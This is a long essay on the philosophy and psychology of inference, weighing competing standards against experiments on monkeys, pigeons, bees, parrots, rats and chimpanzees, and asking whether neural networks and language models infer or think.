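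The person who can no longer stand the smell of lutefisk shows another problem. Avoiding a food that made you ill is usually a good policy, so we can call the step from the smell to the nausea sensible. Once she knows that only the portion she ate was poisoned, we can call the step a mistake, but the nausea continues anyway. If this counts as inference to some degree, then a transition can be open to rational criticism even if the system can't respond to any of it, and the standard no longer requires responsiveness to reasons.

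The problem may come from judging transitions one at a time. In a case that Melis adapts, Sam infers that Real Madrid lost from the fact that Barcelona won, and the two teams did play each other that day. But Sam hates Real Madrid so much that she would have concluded this from almost any premise. Her step looks fine on its own, and looks bad only when compared with the steps she would have taken from other premises. Melis therefore requires that a thinker would not have based the conclusion on the premises unless they gave it reasonable support, and that she would give up the conclusion if she came to reject one of them and had no other reason for it. Adding these requirements to the inclusive account would exclude the lutefisk case without making language or logic a requirement again.

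Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that if every transition that goes beyond its input is an inference, then vision trivially involves inference. They would prefer to find out whether it does. *Literal Perceptual Inference* takes the opposite side, defending the view that Helmholtz's unconscious inferences are inferences in the full sense and that certain neural network models carry them out. Another dispute is whether the states in early vision represent anything or only carry information, as a tree's rings do about its age. A chapter discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Inference and Consciousness* finds the attempts to show that they represent so problematic that it treats talk of inference below the level of the person as at best a useful step towards a better theory.

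### Three systems under four standards

The four standards lead to different verdicts on the same cases, such as the hospital's network sorting a chest scan, a lioness watching a giraffe in a river bed, and a language model that answers "it is cold out" after reading that the pond is frozen and that ponds freeze only when it is cold.

| Standard | Scan classifier | Lioness | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
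| Logical rule applied to sentence-like states (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum) | No | Unknown | Depends on its internal states |
| Step that works whatever the content (Shea's distinction, used strictly) | Probably not | Unknown | Probably in part |
| Similarity judgement in pursuit of a goal (Buckner) | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Rationally evaluable transition (Laukaityte and Colombo) | Possibly, near the associative end | Yes | Possibly |

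For the classifier, Shea cites Güçlü and van Gerven's analysis of a network that sorts images. Its layers seemed to turn edges and blobs into contours and textures, and those into parts of objects. This suggests that each arrangement of edges has its own result, which would make the steps content-specific. Under Buckner's standard, the relevant feature is the network's confidence. If the hospital's program sends every doubtful scan to a specialist, it behaves much like an animal that chooses the third symbol. But an engineer set the threshold for doubt, and the network doesn't lose anything it was trying to get when it answers wrongly. Laukaityte and Colombo's definition has a related difficulty, because the information in a scan matters to the patient and not to the network.

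The lioness is the reverse case. She has goals, and her choice can clearly be evaluated, but nobody knows whether she thinks in anything like sentences. Melis points out that it is very hard to tell from the outside what format an animal reasons in. A defender of the strictest standard should therefore say that the question is open, not that the lioness fails.

Passing a strict standard also doesn't guarantee passing the others. A program that proves theorems by applying modus ponens to stored formulas has structured states and a built-in rule, so it comes close to meeting Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, at least if we count its formulas as representations. But it has no goals or sense of confidence, so it would fail Buckner's standard, which the lioness passes easily.

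The word "architecture" could mislead when applied to the language model. Engineers use it for the layout of a network before training, which doesn't include modus ponens. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use it for whatever makes a rule true of the system's transitions when nothing interferes, and trained weights could do that. Shea mentions some evidence that parts of such models do fairly general work, like attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence, which is why the table's entry is "probably in part". Whether the model also has sentence-like states is harder to judge. The prompt about the pond is made of sentences, but that doesn't show that the model's internal states are sentence-like. If the model turns those sentences into patterns that keep "the pond is frozen" as a separate part, a rule could apply to that part whatever it was about. If it blends everything into one overall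 pattern that happens to lead to "cold", no such rule applies, though the user would read the same answer.

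## Ruling out learned discrimination in tests of logical choice

Psychologists who study animals also see only the animal's answer and have to work out what produced it. Before crediting an animal with inference, they should write down the best *discriminative explanation* of its success, an account that uses only learned responses to features of the input. They can then look for a case where this explanation and inference predict different choices. Two well-known tests of animal logic show how this works. In both, the best discriminative explanation is not the first one that comes to mind.

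### Five items in a row

*Transitive inference is* concluding, for example, that Ann is taller than Carol because Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol. Experimenters can't tell a monkey the premises, so they use rewards to teach it. When A and B appear together, picking A brings food and picking B doesn't. The monkey is likewise rewarded for picking B over C, C over D, and D over E. The experimenter then offers B and D, which have never appeared together. *Transitive choice* is a safer name for picking B, since that choice may not require any inference.

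Zentall explains that the task needs more than three items because, with only A, B and C, a child could learn that A is always tall and C never is, and answer correctly without using B. Peter Bryant and Tom Trabasso therefore trained children on four pairs, so the test could leave out the items at both ends.

An obvious discriminative explanation is that the animal goes by how often each item pays.

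| Item | Beats | Loses to | How often picking it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | nothing | 100% |
| B | C | A | 50% |
| C | D | B | 50% |
| D | E | C | 50% |
| E | nothing | D | 0% |

Counting rewards gives no reason to prefer B to D. Yet *Popperian Dogs* (Huber, 2026) reports that squirrel monkeys trained in this way almost always chose B. The experimenters took this as a sign that the monkeys had mentally represented the whole series.

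A better discriminative explanation is that the learner gives each item a single value and picks whichever item has the higher one. To get the trained pairs right, it must value A above B, B above C, C above D, and D above E. Any values that do this, such as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, also put B above D. The learner doesn't need to know that "beats" is transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

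It doesn't need to see the whole series to find such values either. Say that every item starts at 0. After each pair, the learner shifts the two values by equal amounts in opposite directions, until the winner's is exactly 1 above the loser's. One round of training then goes like this:

| After learning | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B beats C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
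| C beats D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.88 | 0 |
| D beats E | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.94 |

B is already above D, and more rounds bring the values closer to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Chess ratings work similarly. Each game changes only the two players' ratings, but the ratings can predict the results of games between people who have never played each other.

Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, get a similar result with least squares, a standard statistical method for fitting a formula to data. Their method includes no explicit assumption about order or transitivity, but it chooses correctly between items that were never paired in training. It also reproduces the *symbolic distance effect*, the tendency of animals and people to do better on pairs that are further apart in the series. Giving each item a single value would explain this effect.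 B and D differ by 2 and A and E by 4, so a small random error is less likely to reverse the order of A and E.

A learner that only memorised the four pairs would have no basis for choosing between B and D. Real learners may combine the two methods, and *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) analyses a simple model of network learning that combines them. Part of the model's response depends on each item separately, and part depends on the particular combination of items. On untrained pairs, the response depends only on the difference between the two items' ranks. A network can therefore memorise every pair it was trained on and still make transitive choices on the rest.

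Not every network will do this. In *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) proved that models encode transitive relations automatically if they represent a pair by adding separate contributions from each item. They also found that networks free to change their own representations during training did poorly on the task, although the same freedom helps on many others.

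A single value for each item can't represent a cycle such as rock, paper, scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A would need a higher value than B, B a higher value than C, and C a higher value than A, which is impossible. Animals and people can learn such cycles, so they must be able to store more than one value for each item. They may still rely on single values when those are enough.

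### Forty rewards for F

Rewarding one item far more often than the others can help separate the explanations. Lazareva and Wasserman taught pigeons the four pairs and then gave some of them hundreds of extra trials with D and E. If the birds chose according to the number of rewards, they should have come to prefer D to B. They kept choosing B, unlike the associative models that Lazareva and Wasserman simulated, which either fell to chance or began with a strong bias towards D.

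Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, put the extra trials at the beginning. Three macaques learned lists of seven pictures, A to G, and each session started with 40 trials of F against G, in which F was always the correct choice. The monkeys then saw F beside new pictures, all of which ranked above it. Thirty-three students did the same task with half as many trials.

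About 80% of the students chose F the first time it appeared with a new picture, but they had reversed this preference by the fourth time. The monkeys chose F less than half the time from the first such pair onward. In both species, the early rewards for F had no lasting harmful effect on learning the rest of the list.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that their results are hard to reconcile with any account that gives each item a strength of association with reward. This seems right for accounts that add up rewards, but the learner in the second table would fit the results well. After one trial with F and G, it would value them at 0.5 and −0.5, and the other 39 trials would change nothing because no error would remain. It would then choose F over a new picture valued at 0, as the students did. One correction would put the new picture at 0.75 and F at −0.25. The pigeons' extra trials with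 D and E would also leave its values unchanged if it had already learned the pairs.

Transitive inference can't explain the monkeys' immediate avoidance of F either. Nothing in the session had yet connected F with the new picture, so they had no premises from which to infer which was higher. But each monkey had gone through between 20 and 76 sessions, with new pictures every time, and the pictures in the opening block were always the two lowest. Jensen and colleagues think the monkeys had learned this. They might have concluded it from earlier lists, or they might have acquired a habit of picking a new picture over one from the opening block. Opening a session with A and B instead would not distinguish these possibilities, since in either case the monkeys would choose wrongly at first. How quickly they adjusted might be more informative.

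### Honey bees and forgotten premises

Another weakness of the reward table is that animals usually learn only about the items they pick. Suppose a pigeon makes one mistake in ten on the pairs at the ends of the list and three in ten on the pairs in the middle. In ten trials of each pair, it picks B over A once and gets no food, and picks B over C seven times and gets food each time. Picking B therefore brings food seven times out of eight, or 88%. The pigeon also picks D over C three times and gets no food, and picks D over E nine times and gets food each time, so picking D brings food nine times out of twelve, or 75%. The pigeon could then prefer B to D just by remembering how often each brought food.

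To avoid this problem, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025), in *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, controlled every reward. They strapped 211 honey bees into small tubes and trained them with five smells. A hungry bee sticks out its tongue when sugar water touches its antennae, and it soon does the same for a smell that comes just before the sugar. The losing smell in each pair came after the sugar, which teaches a bee that no sugar will follow that smell. The bees then smelled all five without sugar, and they responded most to the smell that had always won and least to the one that had always lost. In all five groups, they responded about equally to B and D.

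Giurfa and colleagues conclude that the bees went by the overall reward history of each smell, with extra weight on the last pair they had learned. The results support this, but the experiment is a weaker test of transitive choice than it seems. In the two groups that learned the pairs in order along the list, the bees responded about equally to B, C and D at the end, although they had distinguished B from C and C from D right after learning each pair. A learner with one value per item must rank B above D only if it still gets every trained pair right, and these bees didn't. They also met each smell on its own, so they never had to choose between two. Giurfa and colleagues suspect that the bees' memory was the limit, and a bee that can't remember the premises can't draw the conclusion from them, however well it reasons.

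Paper wasps preferred B to D in an earlier experiment in which the losing colour came with an electric shock. But the wasps could move freely, and the experimenters didn't record how long they spent on each colour, so reward counting could explain that result.

### Joining two lists

A harder test starts with two separate lists, A to D and E to H. The experimenter then teaches a single new pair, D over E, and tests items from different lists, such as C and F. Monkeys and people can do this. The learner that adjusts only the two items in front of it can't:

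| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After learning both lists | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| After D beats E | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Values that fit the joint list | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

After training on the new pair, the learner wrongly prefers F to C, and even D to C, contrary to its earlier training. To order the joint list correctly, it would have to raise the values of A, B and C and lower those of F, G and H without seeing any of them.

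*Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (Miconi and Kay, 2025) describes networks that do something like this. Miconi and Kay trained them in 30,000 short episodes, each with a new list of random items. Within an episode, a network could change some of its own connections as it got answers right or wrong. Between episodes, an algorithm adjusted the network so that it would learn the next list better. The method of learning emerged from this training rather than being designed, and it was similar in nearly all 30 runs. When such a network is shown D and E, it reactivates their neighbours C and F from earlier trials and shifts their values too. After four trials with D and E, these networks could order items across both lists. Like monkeys, they did badly on C and D, the pair next to the join.

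Two of the 30 runs produced networks that updated only the items being shown. These networks did passably at transitive choice but failed to join lists. Joining lists is therefore the better test, because it rules out a discriminative explanation that ordinary transitive choice does not, though it does not rule out all of them. The successful networks still relied on an association, reactivating C because it had appeared with D earlier. They had also practised learning lists, though not joining them, over 30,000 episodes.

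### Is building the order the inference?

A learner that has given items A to E the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 only has to compare 1 with −1 when B and D appear. Miconi and Kay say that their networks' choices work like a learned reflex. If there is any inference, it must happen earlier, while the learner is forming the order.

There is a case for calling this inference. The order depends on the trained pairs, and it gives answers that nobody trained. The final comparison also works the same way whatever the items are, which is what Shea looks for when he separates rules from associations. Laukaityte and Colombo, who count any rationally evaluable transition as inference, could readily accept it.

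But the values don't preserve the premises. If B is at 1 and D is at −1, we can't tell from those numbers whether the learner saw B beat D or worked it out through C. Suppose somebody discovers that the feeder was faulty and that C should never have beaten D. A person who had relied on that result to infer that B beats D would now have a reason to drop the conclusion. The learner with values has no separate premise or conclusion to drop, so it would need new training. Its values also lack the sentence-like parts that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. Building an order therefore counts as inference on the inclusive standards but not on the stricter ones.

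People also build such orders, and they sometimes go beyond the evidence. In *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input* (2026), people learned from the same small set of comparisons. Each person formed a stable overall ranking, but the rankings differed from one another and from the true order. If people had relied only on what the comparisons implied, they should have left some of the order open.

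People can also reason one step at a time. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two methods in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*. Most people know that windmills are larger than toasters without thinking about anything in between. But if they are told that, among four strangers, Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen and Owen is taller than Zoe, they may have to go through the names one by one to compare Leo with Zoe.

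Distant pairs should be easier to judge with stored values but harder with separate steps, because each step is another chance to go wrong. A person who gets each step right 90% of the time will get both steps from B to D right 81% of the time, but all four from A to E only about 66% of the time.

Forty people learned one order of seven items and were more accurate on pairs that were further apart in that order. They then saw new items with the neighbouring pairs displayed on the screen, and now they were less accurate on distant pairs and took much longer over them. Language models mostly followed the same pattern. They did better on familiar facts, such as which of two countries has more people, when the two were far apart in population. They did worse on distant pairs when given invented facts about people's heights, and 15 of 18 models showed both effects. When the models could write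 out their working, 18 of 19 needed more of it for distant pairs.

The usual distance effect in pigeons and monkeys suggests that they compare stored values, though it can't show how they acquired those values. The reverse effect is good evidence that a system works through the premises when it answers. It is weaker evidence that the system does so because the premises support the conclusion, since following a chain of names could be a well-practised routine.

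Animals rarely get the chance to show the reverse effect. A monkey learns the pairs over many trials, when stored values would be most useful, and is not shown the premises alongside the test question. Its usual distance effect may therefore reflect how it is taught as much as any limit on its reasoning.

### The empty cup

The other test needs much less training. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups without letting the animal see which, then shows it that one cup is empty. Great apes, some parrots and crows, and two-year-old children choose the other cup. They might be reasoning "it is in A or B; it isn't in A; so it is in B". Psychologists call this behaviour inference by exclusion, but *choice by exclusion* is again the safer name.

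Martin-Ordas (2024), in *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees*, describes two ways to succeed without this deduction. An animal could avoid the empty cup and take the other because it is the only one left. Or it could treat each cup as a separate "maybe", without connecting the two. Seeing that A is empty then rules out A but doesn't make the animal any surer about B.

Adding cups can expose these strategies. In a three-cup version, the experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen while a third cup stays in view, then shows that one of the two is empty. An animal that only avoids the empty cup should pick at random from the other two, but great apes consistently chose the one that had been behind the screen. Treating each cup as a separate possibility could still explain this choice, because the apes had no reason to think the third cup held food.

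The four-cup version, which Mody and Carey devised for children, has two pairs of cups with food in one cup of each pair. If one cup is shown to be empty, its partner must have food, while each cup in the other pair has a 50% chance. An animal that treats the cups separately would consider the three remaining cups equally likely to have food.

| Strategy | Right with two cups | Right with three | Right with four |
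|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the empty cup | Always | Half the time | A third of the time |
| Separate maybes | Always | Always | A third of the time |
| Go to the empty cup's neighbour | Always | Depends on the layout | Always, if partners stand together |
| "A or B; not A; so B" | Always | Always | Always |

Among children, only those older than three succeeded with four cups. Griffin, a grey parrot tested by Irene Pepperberg and colleagues, did better than five-year-olds, and Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported success in baboons. These results make it hard to argue that the task requires language, but only if the animals weren't using the neighbour strategy in the table, which is to choose the cup next to the empty one. The four-cup design doesn't rule this out by itself, so Pepperberg and colleagues ran extra trials to check that Griffin hadn't just learned this strategy.

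Martin-Ordas adapted the tests for wild-caught bumblebees, using paper strips dipped in sugar water or plain water instead of cups. In the four-strip test, 30 bees first explored two pairs of strips, with sugar on one strip in each pair. Each bee then tried a single strip without sugar before choosing among all four positions. The bees chose the partner of the sugarless strip 64.7% of the time. Martin-Ordas compared this with 50%, the rate expected if a bee picks a pair at random and avoids the strip it has just tried. This is a stricter comparison than one in three, the rate expected if a bee treats the three remaining strips as separate possibilities.

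However, the layout allows a simpler explanation. The partners were 4 millimetres apart and the two pairs were 15 millimetres apart, so a bee that went back to where it had just been and tried the nearest other strip would have been right. Martin-Ordas considers a similar possibility, that the sugarless strip drew a bee's attention to that pair. She argues against this because the strips went in only when the bee was some distance away. She also cites her three-strip experiment, in which the middle strip's neighbours were equally close to it. When the middle strip had no sugar, the bees chose the correct neighbour 64% of the time and the other only 23%.

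That reply would be stronger if the two neighbours had been alike in other ways. In the earlier trials of the three-strip experiment, sugar had come from only two of the three positions, including the correct neighbour but not the wrong one. A bee that had just found no sugar at one of those two positions could therefore have succeeded by returning to the other. Martin-Ordas stresses that the bees succeeded from the first test trial, which excludes learning during the test but not habits from the earlier trials.

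Touch screens remove the problem of neighbouring cups but introduce a new one, which is that some birds like new things. O'Hara, Auersperg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference by Exclusion in Goffin Cockatoos*, taught 12 parrots that one picture paid and another didn't. The birds then saw four kinds of pairs:

- The losing picture and new picture 1. The bird should choose picture 1, since the other never pays.
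- The winning picture and new picture 2. The bird should choose the winner.
- Picture 1 and new picture 3. The bird should stay with picture 1.
- Picture 2 and new picture 4. The bird should choose picture 4, since picture 2 appeared with a winner and so must be a loser.

A bird that always prefers new pictures would fail on the second and third pairs. Guessing would get all four right one time in 16, and Huber reports that most of the birds passed. But a bird could also pass with a mixture of habits, by avoiding pictures that brought no reward, repeating choices that did, and choosing the newer picture when neither rule applies. O'Hara and colleagues made this less likely by including new pictures that were never rewarded in the training, and they acknowledge that the birds also used strategies other than exclusion.

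### Morgan's canon

The bumblebees either inferred where the sugar was or used one habit in the three-strip test and another in the four-strip test. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough to explain it, a rule now known as *Morgan's canon*. Under this rule, we should attribute the bees' choices to the two habits.

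The canon protects against the temptation to describe animal behaviour in cognitively rich terms. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020) uses transitive choice as an example of this temptation. The history of the task supports the warning, because the preference for B over D looked like logic until people worked out that one value per item could produce it.

In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail went much further than the canon, arguing that association could explain all the intelligent behaviour of animals and that vertebrate species didn't differ in intelligence. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, reply with evidence from birds. For example, New Caledonian crows can plan three steps ahead, using one tool to get another that will reach the food, when each part of the task is out of sight of the others.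 In addition, rats, hamsters and tree shrews don't seem to choose by exclusion. Rats are very good at learning associations, so they should be able to choose this way if it required nothing more.

But failures are hard to interpret. Apes did much better at getting food past a trap in a tube when they could pull it towards them instead of pushing it away. Similarly, a rat that fails a test with cups may be poor at exclusion, or may just have trouble with the cups. Bastos and Taylor concede that Macphail was right about this, and add that ambiguous failures often go unpublished. So the published record may make animals look more successful than they are.

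Critics object that the canon is biased against inference. If both explanations predict the same choices, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either, yet the canon requires accepting the lower one. Wrongly denying that an animal can infer is as much a mistake as wrongly crediting it with inference. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick has proposed accepting neither explanation until the evidence favours one. Morgan later allowed higher explanations for animals that had shown the higher ability elsewhere.

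It is also often unclear which explanation is lower. A learner that stores one value per item needs many trials to order the items, while someone who reasons in steps can answer after hearing each premise once. Each habit that would explain the bumblebees' choices is simple, but a defender of this explanation has to add a new habit for each experiment. On Buckner's account, an animal can infer by judging similarities, so a discriminative explanation may describe the inference instead of competing with it.

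Applying the canon consistently would rule out inference in people too. The people who learned Russin's seven items behaved as if they were comparing stored values, yet nobody concludes that they can't reason. The same people showed the opposite pattern when the premises were new. One task can therefore show that a system didn't need inference to succeed, but not that it is incapable of inference.

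Fitzpatrick's rule seems the better one, and it requires the experimenter to find cases where the explanations predict different behaviour. With the four cups, she could show the animal that one cup is empty and then reveal that this cup has a false bottom with room for food underneath. An animal that had inferred where the food was should lose its preference for the partner cup, which might now be empty after all, whereas an animal with a habit of going to the empty cup's partner should still go there. Experiments on whether chimpanzees revise their beliefs use a similar idea.

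## Changing the reasons and watching for a change in behaviour

Showing an animal that a cup has a false bottom changes what the empty cup is evidence of, but it doesn't train the animal to choose differently. Experimenters can do the same with rats, people and language models. They let the subject settle on a response, change a reason for that response, and see what the subject does before rewards or corrections can train a new one. If the response changes straight away, it can't have been a fixed habit.

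The new information has to arrive separately from the response. Suppose a rat presses a lever, gets a pellet that makes it ill, and presses less afterwards. The law of effect predicts this drop because discomfort followed the press, so the drop wouldn't show that the rat knew what the lever was for.

### Spoiling the pellets

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson avoided this problem in a 1981 experiment. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes it. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets and got injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill, until they ate fewer pellets. A second group got the pellets and the injections at separate times. When all the rats could press the lever again, this time without getting pellets, those that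 had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

Psychologists call this *outcome devaluation*. No pellets arrived during the test, so pressing never led to a nasty one. If past rewards had only strengthened a link between the lever and pressing, the two groups should have pressed equally often. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that the difference requires the rat to know that pressing brings pellets and to be able to use the pellets' present value in deciding whether to press.

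This is good evidence against a simple habit, but it doesn't rule out association. The thought of pressing might bring up the thought of a pellet, which now brings up nausea. These two links would reduce the pressing without the rat drawing any conclusion because something else supports it. On Buckner's account, we could still reasonably credit the rat with a practical inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would want evidence of sentence-like states and a logical rule, which lever presses can't easily provide.

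Researchers also disagree about how the rat learns that the pellets have lost their value. In earlier experiments, Balleine and Dickinson gave thirsty rats one session of pressing for sugar water, followed by one injection. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. Robert Rescorla then found an effect after one injection without a second taste.

Balleine and colleagues tried to reconcile these results by having 16 rats perform two actions in order. Half had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get the sugar water, and the others did the reverse. Half the rats got the injection immediately after drinking, and the rest got it six hours later, when it should no longer have put them off the drink. In a test the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In another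 experiment, tasting the sugar water again reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

Their explanation is that classical conditioning influences an action close to the reward, while an earlier action depends on the value the rat has experienced. If they are right, a rat can learn that pressing leads to sugar water, fall ill after drinking it, and still not connect the two until it tastes the drink again and finds it unpleasant. A person who knew both facts could work out, without another taste, that there was no point in pressing.

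### When a press becomes a habit

With enough training, a rat's pressing can stop depending on the pellet's value, so that the rat keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots data in which the effect of devaluation at the start of the test differed between rats that had earned 120 rewards and rats that had earned 360.

The amount of training needed to form a habit varies a great deal. Bouton (2021) reports in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* that about 360 pairings of press and pellet can produce a habit when the lever is available throughout a long session. He and his colleagues also trained rats to press only during a 30-second tone. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 pairings, these rats still pressed less once the pellets had lost their value.

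The difference seems to depend partly on how predictable the pellets were. Rewards came at random intervals averaging 30 seconds, so the rat got nothing during half the tones. When the experimenters made sure every tone brought at least one pellet, but kept the total number of pairings the same, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that an animal pays less attention to what it is doing when it can predict the result. But he also found that when the signal to start was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed a habit whether or not every trial brought food.

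A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still be able to act for a goal. Bouton reports that a new setting or an unexpected reward can make the pressing depend on the pellet's value again, so the habit seems to suppress the earlier knowledge without erasing it. If a heavily trained animal or network fails a test, we should therefore be slow to conclude that it could never have passed.

*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that experimenters haven't always been able to repeat the effect of long training in animals, and it is even harder to produce in people. In one of five experiments by de Wit and colleagues, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist. A square on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Some students had two practice trials with each signal and others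 had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come to it, and watched whether they still pressed that pedal. Students who had practised longer were no more likely to press it, and the other four experiments didn't produce habits either.

Until then, a single experiment by Tricomi and colleagues had shown the effect in people. Participants pressed keys for snacks, then ate their fill of one snack. Those who had trained for three days were less likely to stop pressing for that snack than those who had trained for one. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that many apparent habits in this kind of task come from weak devaluation, since a participant who still wants more of the snack has a reason to keep pressing.

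A subject's failure to change its behaviour is evidence against inference only if the reasons changed for that subject. De Wit and colleagues asked their students afterwards whether they had believed that the disconnected wrist was safe. An experimenter can check whether a rat still eats the pellets. With a language model, an experimenter can ask about the new fact directly to check that the model has registered it, before concluding that the model ignored the fact's consequences.

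### Stones, leaves and pictures of apples

Devaluing a pellet changes what the rat wants, whereas the news about the chiller under the pond changes what the evidence supports. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees respond to the second kind of change. They ran five experiments, each with 15 to 23 chimpanzees, at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda (Nautilus, *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*).

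The experimenters hid food in one of two containers and gave the chimpanzee a clue that favoured one of them. After the chimpanzee chose a container, it received a clue that favoured the other and chose again. In the first experiment, the strong clue was seeing the food in a container and the weak clue was hearing it rattle. Some trials began with the strong clue and others with the weak one.

Suppose that seeing food in a container makes it nine times as likely as the other to hold the food, and hearing a rattle makes it twice as likely. If a rational chimpanzee sees food in container A and then hears a rattle in B, the odds are 9 to 2 in favour of A, so it should stay with A. If it first hears a rattle in A and then sees food in B, the odds are 9 to 2 in favour of B, so it should switch. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch in both cases, and one that always stuck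 with its first choice would stay in both.

The chimpanzees switched more often when the first clue was the weak one. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on what appear to be the same experiments, gives the statistics for two versions with 15 animals each (χ² = 14.03 and χ² = 20.52). Chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in a thousand. These figures don't measure the size of the effect, but Nautilus reports that the chimpanzees made rational choices two or three times as often as non-rational ones, so non-rational choices were still common.

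Simple discrimination could explain the behaviour so far. Seeing an apple may just attract a chimpanzee more than hearing a rattle does. An animal could behave the same way without treating anything as evidence, by adding three points to a container's score for a sighting and one for a rattle, then choosing the container with the higher score.

Defeaters are harder to explain this way. In the sound version, a chimpanzee heard something rattle in a container and chose it. The experimenter then pulled out either a stone, which could have made the noise and so meant it no longer suggested food, or a leaf, which left the noise unexplained. In the sight version, the chimpanzee chose a container after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen that either had a picture of an apple glued to it or was clear.

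The 22 chimpanzees changed their choice more often after a stone or a picture than after a leaf or a clear screen (χ² = 16.27, p < 0.001). The test found no sign that the effect differed between sight and sound, but with only 22 animals it could have missed a modest difference.

The leaf makes this a good design. Neither a stone nor a leaf is food, and the experimenter produced an object either way, so a chimpanzee that habitually left whenever something inedible came out would have left in both cases. The test with the screens is less convincing, because an animal might lose interest on seeing that the apple-like thing is flat, without connecting this to its earlier glimpse. Simple habits could also explain the results if the chimpanzees had learned something specific about rattles and stones, but the pictures would require a separate habit.

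When a chimpanzee has two containers to choose from and no other clue, a defeater that removes the evidence for one makes the odds even again, so either choice would be reasonable. The relevant measure is therefore how much more often the animals switched than in the comparison trials. ScienceAlert describes them as turning to more reliable clues, and if there was even slight evidence for the other container, switching was the better choice.

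Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence by reflecting on their own thinking. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts this with "unreflective responsiveness to evidence", which an amoeba shows when it follows a chemical trail to food. But an animal could reason in ways an amoeba can't without reflecting on its evidence. A chimpanzee could first suppose that an apple made the noise, and then that a stone did. It would be reasoning about the causes of noises, without needing to think about its own beliefs or what supports them.

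That would still be more than discrimination. The stone changed the choice by changing what the noise was evidence for, which is also how the news about the chiller works. This doesn't show that the animals meet Boghossian's taking condition, because the experiment can't distinguish an animal that takes the noise to support a conclusion from one that only keeps track of what made the noise. The abstract's experiment on rivals has the same limit. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had seen no evidence themselves and a competitor had good evidence for the opposite choice, though this result was statistically much weaker (p = 0.043). They could see whether the competitor had evidence even when they couldn't see the evidence itself.

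### Must a thinker be mostly rational?

Two arguments say that language models could never respond to evidence in this way. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that thinkers are by nature rational, that ChatGPT doesn't respond correctly to its evidence, and that it therefore isn't a thinker. As Gottlieb and colleagues set the argument out, it runs:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
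2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

"Rational" here means making correct inferences in most cases, and an inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail or confirm its conclusion. Stoljar and Zhang base the second premise on the view that a model's starting beliefs would always be about patterns in words, such as how often "France" turns up near "Paris". Such beliefs don't support the conclusion that the city of Paris is in France. If the conclusion is also about words, the inference may be correct, but then the model is only thinking about words.

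The second premise is open to challenge, because how people use words can be evidence about the world. Someone who had never heard of Paris, but found it described as a French city in a thousand separately written travel books, would have an excellent reason to believe that it is in France. Stoljar and Zhang could answer that she knows what books are and why travel writers tend to get such things right. But then the model's inferences would be bad because it lacks this background knowledge, and whether a given model lacks it is an empirical question.

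Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They point out that inferring is a kind of thinking even when the inference is bad, so a model that was irrational, in the sense of making bad inferences, would still be thinking. On Buckner's account, for example, a lioness who attacks a giraffe on sand that is slightly too thin, and gets kicked in the head, has made a bad inference.

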